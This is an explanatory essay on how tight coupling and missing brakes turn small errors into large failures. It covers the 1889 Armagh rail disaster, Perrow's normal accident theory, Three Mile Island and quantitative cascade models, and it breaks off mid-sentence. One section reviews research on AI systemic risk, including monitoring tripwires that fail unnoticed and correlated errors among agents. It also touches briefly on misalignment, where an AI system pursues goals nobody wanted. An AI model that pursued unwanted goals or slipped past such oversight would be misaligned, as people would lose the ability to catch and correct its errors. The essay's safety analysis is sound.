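# How tight coupling and missing brakes turn small errors into large failures in automated systems

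## What tight coupling and brakes are

A system is tightly coupled when a change in one part reaches other parts quickly and reliably, with little spare time, capacity or stock to absorb it. Power grids, stock exchanges and large computer networks are all tightly coupled to some degree. A small fault in such a system can grow into a large failure unless something slows, stops or isolates it first. A brake is any mechanism that does this. Both terms come from machinery, and a railway accident in Ireland in 1889 involved literal couplings and brakes.

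### The Armagh accident

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train left Armagh for the seaside at Warrenpoint with about 940 people, most of them children. It had an engine and 15 vehicles. The line out of Armagh climbs for about three miles, rising one foot in every 75 for most of the way, and the engine stalled about 200 yards short of the top. James Elliott, the railway company's clerk in charge of the train, decided to divide it. The engine would take the first five vehicles to the next station, about a mile and a half on, and come back for the other ten.

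Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, a government railway inspector, reconstructed what followed in the Board of Trade's official report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*. Every vehicle had a vacuum brake, but it gripped only while the engine drew air out of a pipe that ran the length of the train. When a guard disconnected the pipe between the fifth and sixth vehicles, the ten vehicles behind lost their vacuum brakes. They then depended on one hand brake in the last carriage and about ten stones that the guards had put behind the wheels.

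The driver let the front portion roll back slightly to get started, by 12 to 18 inches in the front guard's estimate. The bump pushed the sixth vehicle over the stone behind its wheel. Nine vehicles then ran back onto the brake carriage, crushed the stones near it and pushed it down the hill. An ordinary passenger train had left Armagh about twenty minutes after the excursion. Its crew saw the runaway carriages some 500 yards off and slowed from about 25 miles an hour to about five. The runaways had covered a mile and a half by then and hit the train's engine at perhaps 40 miles an hour. Hutchinson counted 78 dead and 260 injured when he wrote in July. The National Railway Museum's account, in Google Arts & Culture's *Death, Danger and Disaster on the Early Railway*, gives the more usual figure of 80 deaths, while The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* gives 88.

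The hand brake should have held. When Hutchinson repeated the manoeuvre on the same slope with a similar train, the hand brake in the last carriage held all ten vehicles through the same bump, with no stones behind the rear wheels. He concluded that the brake was probably sound on the day of the accident, and that either the guard had not applied it fully or a passenger had moved the handle after the guard climbed down to place stones, possibly while trying to tighten it. He held Elliott most responsible, because Elliott had called the guard away from the brake and had not tested it before dividing the train. Elliott wanted to save time, but Hutchinson estimated that waiting for the next train's engine to push from behind would have lost hardly any time.

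Hutchinson also found that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. An automatic vacuum brake works the opposite way from the one at Armagh. The vacuum holds the brake blocks off the wheels, and air entering the pipe puts them on. If the train separates, the pipe opens and the carriages stop without anyone having to act. Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company* records that the minister responsible, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, confirmed to Parliament that Hutchinson had recommended an automatic brake to the company after a collision 11 years earlier, and that the company had kept the old brake. Hansard also records a statement, which Hicks Beach accepted as practically correct, that 18 per cent of rolling stock on English lines still had no continuous brake and another 22 per cent had one that fell short of the Board of Trade's conditions.

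The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law eleven weeks after the accident and gave the Board of Trade power to order companies to fit every passenger train with continuous brakes that were "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". The Board had to issue individual orders, which took time. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach told the Commons in August 1890 that a dispute about trains carrying both goods and passengers was still holding up the orders for many of the principal companies, but that most companies were already preparing to comply.

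### Coupling, slack and cascades

Coupling is how quickly and reliably a change in one part of a system changes another part. It varies in degree. The organisational scholar Karl Weick, who helped introduce the term "loose coupling" to the study of organisations, recalled in *Loose Coupling* (1988) that he had begun by criticising systems theorists for treating interdependence as a constant.

A system is tightly coupled when its parts have little slack, meaning spare time, capacity or stock that lets a part absorb a disturbance without passing it on. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who made tight coupling one half of a theory of accidents, listed its signs in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps must happen in a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and any buffer or substitute must be designed in because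 nobody will be able to improvise one.

Loosely coupled parts are still connected. Leading Sapiens (2024) quotes a test that Weick devised with Douglas Orton, which classifies parts by whether they respond to each other and whether they remain distinct. Parts that respond without remaining distinct are tightly coupled, parts that do both are loosely coupled, and parts that remain distinct without responding are decoupled.

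The ten carriages at Armagh were tightly coupled in the plainest way, since none could move far without the rest. The two trains were also coupled, though less obviously, because they shared a single track and were separated only by time. The rules let one passenger train follow another after ten minutes. That interval was the slack, and the excursion train used it up by climbing slowly and then stalling, which nobody at Armagh had any means of knowing. Some newer lines already had the block system, under which a train may not enter a stretch of track until the one ahead has cleared it. Hutchinson reckoned that with block working the second train would still have been standing at the platform. The runaway carriages would have lost speed on the gentler slope and the level track before reaching it, and the collision would have been much less severe.

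Dividing the train also disconnected the ten rear vehicles from the engine, which made things worse because the driver could no longer control their brakes. Cutting links at random does not fix tight coupling, because a system needs some of its links to stop the disturbances that others spread.

A cascade is a sequence in which each failure raises the chance of the next. At Armagh, the sixth vehicle rode over its stone, the weight of nine vehicles then fell on the stones further back, and once those had gone, the vehicles were held only by a hand brake that was not fully on. Electrical engineers define the term formally because cascades cause most of the largest power-system failures. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, defines cascading as the uncontrolled successive loss of system elements after an incident at any location (PS-Wiki glossary, *Cascading*).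 A working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, defined the term more broadly and noted that some cascades halt before any customer loses supply (PS-Wiki glossary, *Cascading Outage*). Those cascades seldom lead to a public inquiry, so the published record over-represents the ones that nothing stopped.

A feedback loop is a circular chain of effects in which a disturbance returns to its source, either larger or smaller. A thermostat reduces changes in temperature, whereas a fall in a share price can grow if it triggers automatic sell orders that push the price down further. Armagh had a cascade but no amplifying loop, because nothing further down the hill strengthened the original bump. Where an amplifying loop exists, fixing the first fault may not end the failure.

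### Brakes and fail-safe design

Some brakes need a person to apply them, like the hand brake at Armagh. A circuit breaker is a brake that trips automatically at a set threshold, and the name covers three quite different devices:

- An electrical circuit breaker opens a circuit when the current in it rises too high, before the wiring or equipment overheats.
- A market circuit breaker halts trading in one security, or in a whole market, when prices move past a limit fixed in advance.
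- A software circuit breaker counts failed calls from one program to another and, past a threshold, returns an error at once without making the call, as Fowler explains in *Circuit Breaker*.

The software circuit breaker draws partly on the study of accidents as well as on electrical engineering. Michael Nygard, the programmer who popularised it in *Release It!*, wrote in *Normal Accidents* (2007) that a popular work on disasters had influenced him while he was writing, and that Perrow was one of that work's sources.

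A fail-safe design goes to a safe state when it loses power or a signal. The automatic railway brake is the standard example, since the engine has to keep working to hold the brakes off. Engineers have used the term rather loosely. In *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T* (1968), D. W. Peacock, a researcher at British Rail, traced the idea to the 1889 Act and remarked that nobody had ever defined the quality precisely.

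A circuit breaker has to detect a problem and then act, and it may do neither if its sensor or controller is dead, so it is not necessarily fail-safe. A fail-safe brake acts because something else has stopped working, but it needs a safe state to fall back on. For a train, this is standing still, although a stationary train is an obstacle to the one behind, and the Act gave the Board of Trade power to order block signalling as well as brakes. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent because it cannot safely stop.

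### Four claims

The argument that tight coupling and missing brakes turn small errors into large failures contains four separate claims:

1. Large failures often start from small, unintended errors.
2. Coupling decides how far such an error spreads.
3. A brake that acts in time limits the damage.
4. Hostile intent, human or machine, is not needed.

We cannot tell from one accident whether large failures often start small. That takes counts across many incidents, and the claim would fail if most large failures turned out to begin with storms, attacks or other big shocks. The answer also depends on which event an investigator treats as the start. The trigger at Armagh was a movement of about a foot, but Hutchinson also criticised the choice of an engine with little power to spare and of a driver who had never driven that line. The company had also ignored his advice about brakes for 11 years,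 which is hard to call a small error.

The claim about coupling would be false if the size of a disaster depended only on the size of its trigger. A fair test would introduce the same fault into two systems that differ only in their slack, but real accidents rarely allow that comparison. Much of the evidence in accident reports consists of reasoned estimates of what would have happened under other conditions, such as Hutchinson's view of what the block system would have done.

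Brakes are easier to test, and Armagh provides a rough comparison. The collision also broke the second train apart, and two sections began to roll back towards the town. The guard of one and the driver of the other applied their hand brakes and stopped them after about a quarter of a mile. The slope and type of brake were the same as for the excursion carriages, but the sections were much lighter, and someone applied the brake on each while it was still moving slowly. The Irish Times quotes a railway history which found that serious accidents from inadequate braking ceased once the companies had complied with the Act. That is strong evidence for automatic brakes, though a before-and-after comparison cannot entirely separate their effect from that of the signalling changes the same Act promoted. The claim would fail wherever a brake trips too late or not at all, or shifts the load onto another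 part that cannot bear it.

Armagh alone is enough to show that a large failure doesn't require hostile intent. Elliott was trying to save time, and no court convicted any of the officials who faced charges. But a saboteur could have released the same hand brake on purpose, and the carriages would have run just as far. An attacker may also disable the brake first, which happens only by chance in an accident. Finding out how often intent plays a part would again require counting cases.

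*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, distinguishes systemic risks, which come from the way AI fits into larger systems, from misuse, where people set out to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that nobody wanted it to have. Grey and Segerie write that systemic risks "don't require any single AI system to behave badly", and their examples include cascading failures across connected infrastructure. On this view, harm can arise even when every component works as designed. Parts of the Armagh accident fit that description. The vacuum brake released when the pipe parted, as its makers intended, and the second train left at a time the rules allowed. But Grey and Segerie's category is much wider than coupling, and includes mass unemployment and the concentration of power, where a brake of the kind described here would do little.

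Any of the four claims could be wrong without the others being wrong. For example, slack and brakes would matter just as much if most large blackouts began with severe weather rather than a small error. In another field, every large failure might begin with a typing mistake but spread too fast for any brake to stop it. Perrow pointed out that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. This problem affects nearly all the evidence for the claims.

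## Theories of why accidents arise from system structure

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999) that in some systems, ordinary small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He called the result a system accident, or normal accident. He argued that investigators, who usually look for the person or part that failed, miss the real cause of these accidents. By "normal" he meant that they come from the structure of the system and that trying harder will not eliminate them, although he thought they were rare.

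### Complexity, coupling and Perrow's chart

The theory combines tight coupling with interactive complexity. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. Perrow's signs of it include parts that sit close together, controls that interact, feedback loops, instruments that give only indirect information, and common-mode connections, in which several parts depend on one component and all fail with it. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one is complex in this sense, because a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. Perrow called the opposite kind of system linear. An example is an assembly line, where a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

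A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, and the reverse. Perrow's signs of tight coupling, such as a process that cannot wait, describe how fast and how surely trouble spreads, however easy it is to understand. He therefore drew a chart with four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
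| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, government agencies with several goals |

Perrow expected system accidents where complexity and tight coupling occur together. Complexity lets small failures bypass the safeguards and confuse the operators, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they have worked out what is wrong. When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what has happened, but the tight coupling may leave them unable to save the rest. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but its loose coupling lets it replace an absent teacher and delay or reverse a bad decision. A system's coupling can also change, as when air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible.

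The Armagh collision would count as a component failure accident rather than a normal accident, in Perrow's terms. Railways are tightly coupled but fairly linear, and anyone on the hill could see what was wrong once the carriages began to roll. Perrow thought component failure accidents were preventable and far more common than normal accidents. Tight coupling was enough to turn a small error into a disaster at Armagh. Complexity adds a different problem because operators may not know how to stop the failure.

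### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In that type of reactor, one loop of water carries heat from the core to the steam generators. The heat boils water in a second loop, and the steam drives a turbine.

1. Just after 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. A crew had been clearing a blockage in one of the machines that purify this water, and a leak into the air system that worked the machines' valves was the probable cause. The same kind of leak had occurred at least twice before.
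2. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The reactor could no longer shed its heat, so the pressure in it rose and a relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down as well. Radioactive decay in the core still produced about 6 per cent as much heat as before.
3. The relief valve should have closed again at 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel indicated only that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.
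4. Backup pumps started to supply the steam generators, but a closed valve blocked each of their two lines. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. Eight minutes passed before an operator opened the valves.
5. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to push about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. It was rising, and steam bubbles in the reactor soon pushed it higher even as the reactor lost water. The operators' training had taught them not to let that tank fill up. They shut off one pump and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute.
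6. Shortly after 5 a.m. the main cooling pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators turned them off to protect them, and the top of the core was soon above the water.
7. At 6:22 somebody closed a second valve in line with the one that had stuck, which stopped the leak after 2 hours and 22 minutes. For reasons that remain unclear, the operators waited almost another hour before restoring the emergency flow.

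More than half the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment building stayed intact. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Perrow counted four failures in the Three Mile Island accident. Three had happened before, and he thought the operators could have handled any of the four alone. Investigators found that one of them, the closed backup valves, added to the confusion but otherwise had no significant effect on the outcome. They also concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The pumps were an automatic brake and they worked, but the operators overrode them because they thought the danger was too much water.

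The first 13 seconds are consistent with a process too fast for anyone to interrupt. After that, the operators had more than an hour to save the core, but they did not understand what was happening because more than 100 alarms went off within minutes and the plant lacked the most important instrument. Complexity therefore explains more of this accident than coupling does.

One clue was that the pipe below the relief valve was far too hot, but a slight leak had kept it hot for some time and the operators had grown used to it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) interprets the whole accident as a case of normalisation of deviance, a term from research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. The term means that an organisation gradually comes to accept a departure from its safety rules because nothing has yet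 gone wrong. The paper calls this reading complementary to Perrow's. But it makes the accident a less pure example of his theory, because his ideal system accident is one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns. Perrow objected that each of these is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree on this point and cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Blackout investigators have found protection relays that spread the outages they should have contained. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein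 has conjectured that mechanisms meant to improve reliability similarly contribute to many large computer failures.

Backups also depend on failures being independent. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had made the same mistake on each one, leaving the O-ring seals off the newly fitted oil plugs. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, added that people may take less care when they know somebody else is also checking, and that managers may use the safety margin that backups provide to run the system faster.

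Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need two conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because the process is fast and only the people at the top can see all of it. But operators also need local discretion when the system is complex, because only those close to a small, odd failure have much chance of understanding it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both at once, and saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign. He recommended that society abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident, scale them back sharply, or rebuild them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

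### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and others asked instead why some hazardous organisations so seldom fail. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They found leaders who valued safety as well as performance, backups for people as well as equipment, and efforts to learn from near misses. Karl Weick, who worked on loose coupling, proposed a solution to Perrow's dilemma. If training gives everyone the same assumptions, people far from the top can act immediately and still be consistent with each other.

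On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, though Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor cannot order one. The navy has decentralised only the authority to stop, which is safe because the aircraft can usually go round and try again. Spreading authority is harder where stopping is dangerous, or where one person's decision can interfere with another's.

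Dulac and colleagues have two more basic objections. The first is to Roberts's definition of a high-reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any organisation still in business would qualify, because a hazardous process could in theory go wrong every second. The second is that the organisations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flying in bad weather. If they are right, the research shows that slack makes systems safer, which Perrow would not have disputed, and nobody has shown that good organisation can make a complex, tightly coupled system safe.

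Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses from the American nuclear arsenal. He found that close links between early-warning systems, bombers on airborne alert and command posts had let small technical faults and operator errors grow into serious false alarms. He also found that rival groups within the nuclear forces had protected their own interests, so that training suffered and people often failed to learn from accidents. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate after this comparison, but Perrow is not a neutral judge. No nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour high-reliability theory, and Perrow's opponents can reply that every near miss stopped short of catastrophe. The same record can support either theory unless both sides agree beforehand on how many near misses would be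 too many.

### How many accidents the theory explains

The most direct criticism came from the sociologist Andrew Hopkins in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argued that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its terms are too loosely defined to settle which ones, that it is wrong in some crucial respects, and that it is of little use to policymakers. He added that later versions that bring in power and group interests, such as Sagan's, replace the theory rather than extend it.

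Perrow largely conceded the point about numbers. He wrote that Challenger, the Bhopal chemical leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. But Princeton University Press, which published the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, cites Chernobyl as a case where tests of a new safety system helped cause a meltdown. This illustrates the problem of definition, since a disaster can apparently fit one part of the theory while falling outside its main category.

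The 1999 edition of Perrow's book came close to offering a public test of his theory. It described the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000, as the quintessential normal accident of its time. Many systems did fail on the day, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credited the enormous repair effort, and also admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker tested the theory more carefully, finding ways to measure complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants. Perrow said their results supported the theory, and their work at least shows that complexity and coupling can be measured, which critics had denied.

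Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, argued that the 2008 financial crisis was not a systems accident, although he had earlier listed banking among the systems his theory covered. He agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but blamed senior financiers who knew the risks to their firms, their clients and the public and acted in their own interest anyway. He wrote that complexity and coupling "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive". *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues instead that the crisis was a systems accident in which the by-products of financial innovations interacted.

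The disagreement is partly about what the financiers knew. A banker can know that a loan is reckless without knowing how its failure will combine with thousands of others. Both accounts could therefore be right about different stages, if self-interest led to the bad loans and coupling spread the losses. Perrow's account is compatible with this, since he accepts that coupling made the consequences worse.

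### Accidents as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both sides misunderstand safety. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was right about complexity and coupling but too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Designers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify the system or loosen the coupling between its parts. They can prepare for accidents without foreseeing every cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

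These theories distinguish safety from reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but a system made entirely of reliable parts can still have an accident. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way. Its legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, the software treated the signal as a touchdown, and the engines shut off while the craft was still descending. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so a backup copy of either would not have prevented the crash.

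Leveson's alternative, called STAMP, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole management, acts on a process, receives information back and decides what to do next from its current picture of the process. Control can fail in four ways:

- The controller does not take an action that safety requires.
- It takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances.
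- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops an action too soon or keeps it up for too long.

At Three Mile Island, the operators stopped the emergency water too soon because the water level in the pressurizer misled them about the state of the core. This explanation does not require deciding whether the accident was "normal", and it suggests a remedy, such as adding an instrument that measures the state of the core. However, an analyst can describe almost any accident as inadequate control after it has happened, so the method's value depends on finding such flaws beforehand.

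### What the theories imply about adding a brake

None of these writers makes a formal prediction about brakes, but each account implies one. Perrow's implies that a brake should help if it is simple and adds slack, but may do harm if it adds sensors, controls and connections. Any result could fit this prediction unless researchers measure the system's complexity first. They could then check whether the same brake causes more unexpected failures in a complex plant than in a linear one. Sagan's work suggests also checking whether managers run the plant faster once the brake is in place.

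High-reliability research implies that a brake will work better where crews practise using it and managers do not punish them for false alarms. Researchers could test this fairly by comparing crews with identical equipment, as long as they identify the high-reliability crews by their habits, because selecting them by safety record would guarantee the result.

If Leveson is right, analysts should be able to list in advance the situations in which a brake will act wrongly or fail to act, and later check whether real failures were on the list. If Hopkins's objection is right and nearly all accidents are preventable component failures, ordinary brakes and good maintenance should stop most of them. This is the most hopeful prediction, and counts of accidents by type would help to settle it.

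Disasters are too rare to test these theories quickly. After Bhopal, the US government calculated that 17 releases at American plants over 20 years had the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly were missing. Near misses like these provide more data than disasters do, but only if someone records them.

### Applying the theory to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions. Their workings are opaque, and in markets or on computer networks they act so fast that a human supervisor may not be able to stop an error in time. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near misses, because operators may not recognise one. Monitoring software and tripwires add more parts that can fail without anyone noticing, and people tend to trust an automatic system they are supposed to check.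 Maas cites the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Gulf War, where human approval was formally required but gave little protection.

Maas made an exception for AI whose decisions take effect slowly. A biased program that advises on prison sentences can do serious harm, but courts take time to act on its advice, and during this slack somebody may notice the error. Competition tends to remove such slack, above all in war. Maas suggested limiting the speed or autonomy of AI outside the setting it was built for, and using a variety of designs so that systems do not all fail together.

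Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart and disagreed with Maas about coupling. They judged the AI of the time to be complex but not tightly coupled, since few systems fed one model's output into another, and expected it to move towards the complex, tightly coupled cell that holds nuclear plants. They gave machine translation as an example of a lost brake. Older translation software worked in several steps, with checks between them that could stop an error from passing on, whereas a single neural network now does the whole job. They also proposed a simple new brake for a car that takes spoken instructions through a language model, which was a screen where the user confirms each operation.

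Their judgement about coupling quickly became outdated. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that breaks a task into parts, runs each one several times and acts on the consensus. The paper cites Weick's work with Kathleen Sutcliffe on high-reliability organisations as a model, and equates the consensus with deference to expertise. The airliner's three engines illustrated the problem with this approach. If the models are copies or closely related, they may all make the same mistake, and the consensus will then be wrong.

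*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" among its risks, by which it means that AI agents are too close and too similar, so bad behaviour spreads faster among them. Similarity is closer to what Perrow called a common-mode connection than to tight coupling. The difference matters when choosing a brake. A delay between two agents gives somebody time to stop an error from passing between them, but it doesn't prevent identical agents from failing at the same moment for the same reason.

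Other recent work draws on Leveson. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow to distinguish risks that follow a simple chain of causes from those that arise through interaction, and recommends a hazard-analysis method based on STAMP for the second kind. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises many approaches to AI safety for confusing better performance with greater safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions involved. Maas argues mostly from general features of AI, as do Bianchi and colleagues, and neither paper traces an AI accident through its interacting failures as Perrow did for Three Mile Island.

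Barkett and colleagues focus on the companies that build the technology rather than the technology itself. They argue that commercial pressure, a run of releases without disaster, poor communication between teams and weak outside oversight could lead an AI developer to accept growing risks while following all its own procedures. Their historical cases are Three Mile Island, Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX, and they acknowledge that these show how this happens but not how often it ends in failure. Among other measures, they want safety staff to be able to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship it. The engineers who objected the night before to launching Challenger in freezing weather had no power to stop the launch.

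## Mathematical models of spreading failures and of brakes

Mathematical models can specify how tight coupling must be before small failures become large ones, which Perrow's theory does not. They replace words like "tight" with quantities, such as the number of further failures each failure causes, the spare capacity that remains, and the time a brake takes to act. Their results are only as reliable as their assumptions, and most of these models leave out nearly all the detail of a real system. They are most useful for showing which quantities matter and at what values a small change in one has a large effect.

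### Branching

In the simplest model of a cascade, one part fails, and each failure causes an average of λ (lambda) further failures. The expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + ⋯, which equals 1/(1 − λ) if λ is below 1.

| λ | Expected total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight failures, while the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. When λ is 1, the sum has no limit. When λ is above 1, a failure may still die out by chance, but it may also spread until nearly everything has failed.

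In this model λ measures coupling, and a brake is anything that lowers it. Suppose a brake blocks one in ten of the failures that would otherwise follow. If λ was 0.99, it falls to 0.891, and the expected total number of failures drops from 100 to about 9. If λ was 0.5, the same brake reduces the total only from 2 to 1.8, so an engineer who tested it under those conditions would see little benefit.

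The average is also a poor guide to what operators will usually see. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice when there are many small, independent chances of causing another. Then even at λ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of initial failures cause no others, and a few very large cascades account for most of the average of 100. Such a system could run for years with only minor faults, and its record would look much like that of a safe one.

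The model assumes that λ stays constant throughout the cascade. In many systems it rises, because each failure uses up some of the slack that protects the remaining parts.

### Load redistribution

Suppose ten servers share work equally, each running at 85 per cent of capacity. If one fails, the other nine take over its share and run at 94 per cent, and customers notice nothing. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106 per cent. If overloaded servers crash, all eight will soon fail too.

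The pool had only one and a half servers' worth of spare capacity, so it could absorb the first failure but not the second, even though the second was no worse. In general, a pool of *n* servers running at a fraction *u* of capacity can lose up to *n*(1 − *u*) of them before the rest are overloaded. To survive two losses, these ten would have to run at 80 per cent of capacity or less.

The first failure gives little warning of this, since every request still gets an answer. Even after the second failure, dropping about 6 per cent of the requests would bring the load on the eight remaining servers back down to their full capacity, and the rest of the requests would get through. This brake is called load shedding, and it has to take effect before the next server crashes.

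The example assumes that work moves instantly and evenly and that servers crash as soon as they are full. Real servers usually slow down first. The slowdown gives operators some warning, but it can also start a different kind of failure, as in the retry storm.

### Why more links can absorb shocks or spread them

A larger pool has more places to put displaced work. A hundred servers at 85 per cent of capacity could lose 15 before the others were full, whereas ten could lose only one. Connecting things therefore makes them safer, up to a point.

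Spreading its loans across more banks protects a lender against a single default but exposes it to defaults by more banks. Suppose a bank has lent 20 per cent of its assets to other banks, and has capital worth 4 per cent of its assets, which is the loss it can bear before it becomes insolvent. If it has lent equally to four banks and one repays nothing, it loses 5 per cent of its assets and fails. If it has lent equally to ten, one such default costs it 2 per cent and it survives, but three would cost it 6 per cent and it would fail.

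In *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia used these proportions to simulate 1,000 banks with random links. They assumed that every bank spreads its lending evenly and that a failed bank repays nothing. As they added links, contagion first became more likely, because failures had more routes to follow, and then less likely, because each loan was smaller. They described a "robust-yet-fragile" tendency in well-connected networks, where contagion was rare but could bring down almost every bank when it broke out.

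In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found that which network is most stable depends on the size of the shock. They assumed that every bank owes other banks as much as they owe it, that outside creditors get paid first, and that a bank forced to sell its investments early recovers little. When shocks are small, a network where every bank lends equally to every other is the most stable, and a ring where each bank borrows from one neighbour is the least stable. When shocks exceed a certain size, the fully connected network becomes as fragile as the ring, and groups of banks with only weak links between them are more stable than either.

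*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) models two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each node has a partner in the other network, and works only if its partner works and it is still linked to the main connected part of its own network. Destroying random nodes in one network therefore disables nodes in the other, which disables more in the first. If nodes have four random links each on average, a single network keeps its main connected part until about 75 per cent of its nodes are destroyed, but the paired networks collapse abruptly when about 39 per cent of the nodes in one of them are destroyed.

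In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2012), Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht modelled networks in which small amounts of load land on random nodes, and a node that reaches its limit passes its load to its neighbours. They found that a few links between two networks made large cascades in each less likely, because each could pass excess load to the other. With too many links, cascades that began in one network did more damage in the other. The extra links also let the combined system hold more load, which led to larger cascades.

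The two models give different answers because their links represent different things. In Buldyrev's model, a link is a dependency, so adding one can only give a node another way to fail. In Brummitt's model, a link carries excess load away from a node, which helps while the receiving end has spare capacity. Coupling determines how far an error spreads in all four models, but more coupling does not always mean more spread. The effect depends on what passes along a link and how much spare capacity remains where it arrives.

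### The retry storm

In all of these models a cascade eventually stops, but a metastable failure continues after its original trigger has ended because a feedback loop sustains it. Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced the term to computing in 2021, and the retry storm is the standard example.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step. Clients normally send 30. A client that has received no answer resends its request every four steps. The server processes all requests, including repeats, in order of arrival. One surge in demand passed harmlessly, but another left the server permanently overloaded.

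The length of a surge can make this difference. Suppose demand jumps to 65 requests a step, so the queue grows by 30 a step. After three steps it holds 90 requests. The server can clear those in under three steps, so every client gets its answer in time and none repeats a request. When demand returns to 30, the server has spare capacity for 5 requests a step and clears the backlog in 18 steps.

Now suppose the surge lasts ten steps. The queue then holds at least 300 requests, and a new request waits more than eight steps, so its client sends it three times before getting an answer. Demand has returned to 30 requests a step, but counting repeats, the clients are sending 90 messages a step, and the server can handle only 35. The queue grows, so waits lengthen and clients repeat each request more often.

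The server stays fully busy, but if clients send each request ten times, only one answer in ten is useful, and this share keeps falling. Brooker (2021) described such systems as "down but up" in a blog post on Bronson's paper.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest treating the clients as recovered when fewer than 20 requests are unanswered. The server has 5 spare units of capacity per step, or 20 over the four steps in which each waiting client repeats its request once. Below the limit, the repeats fit into this spare capacity whatever their timing. The limit is cautious. The short surge left 90 requests waiting but did no harm, because they were all recent.

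Two changes remove the failure without adding capacity:

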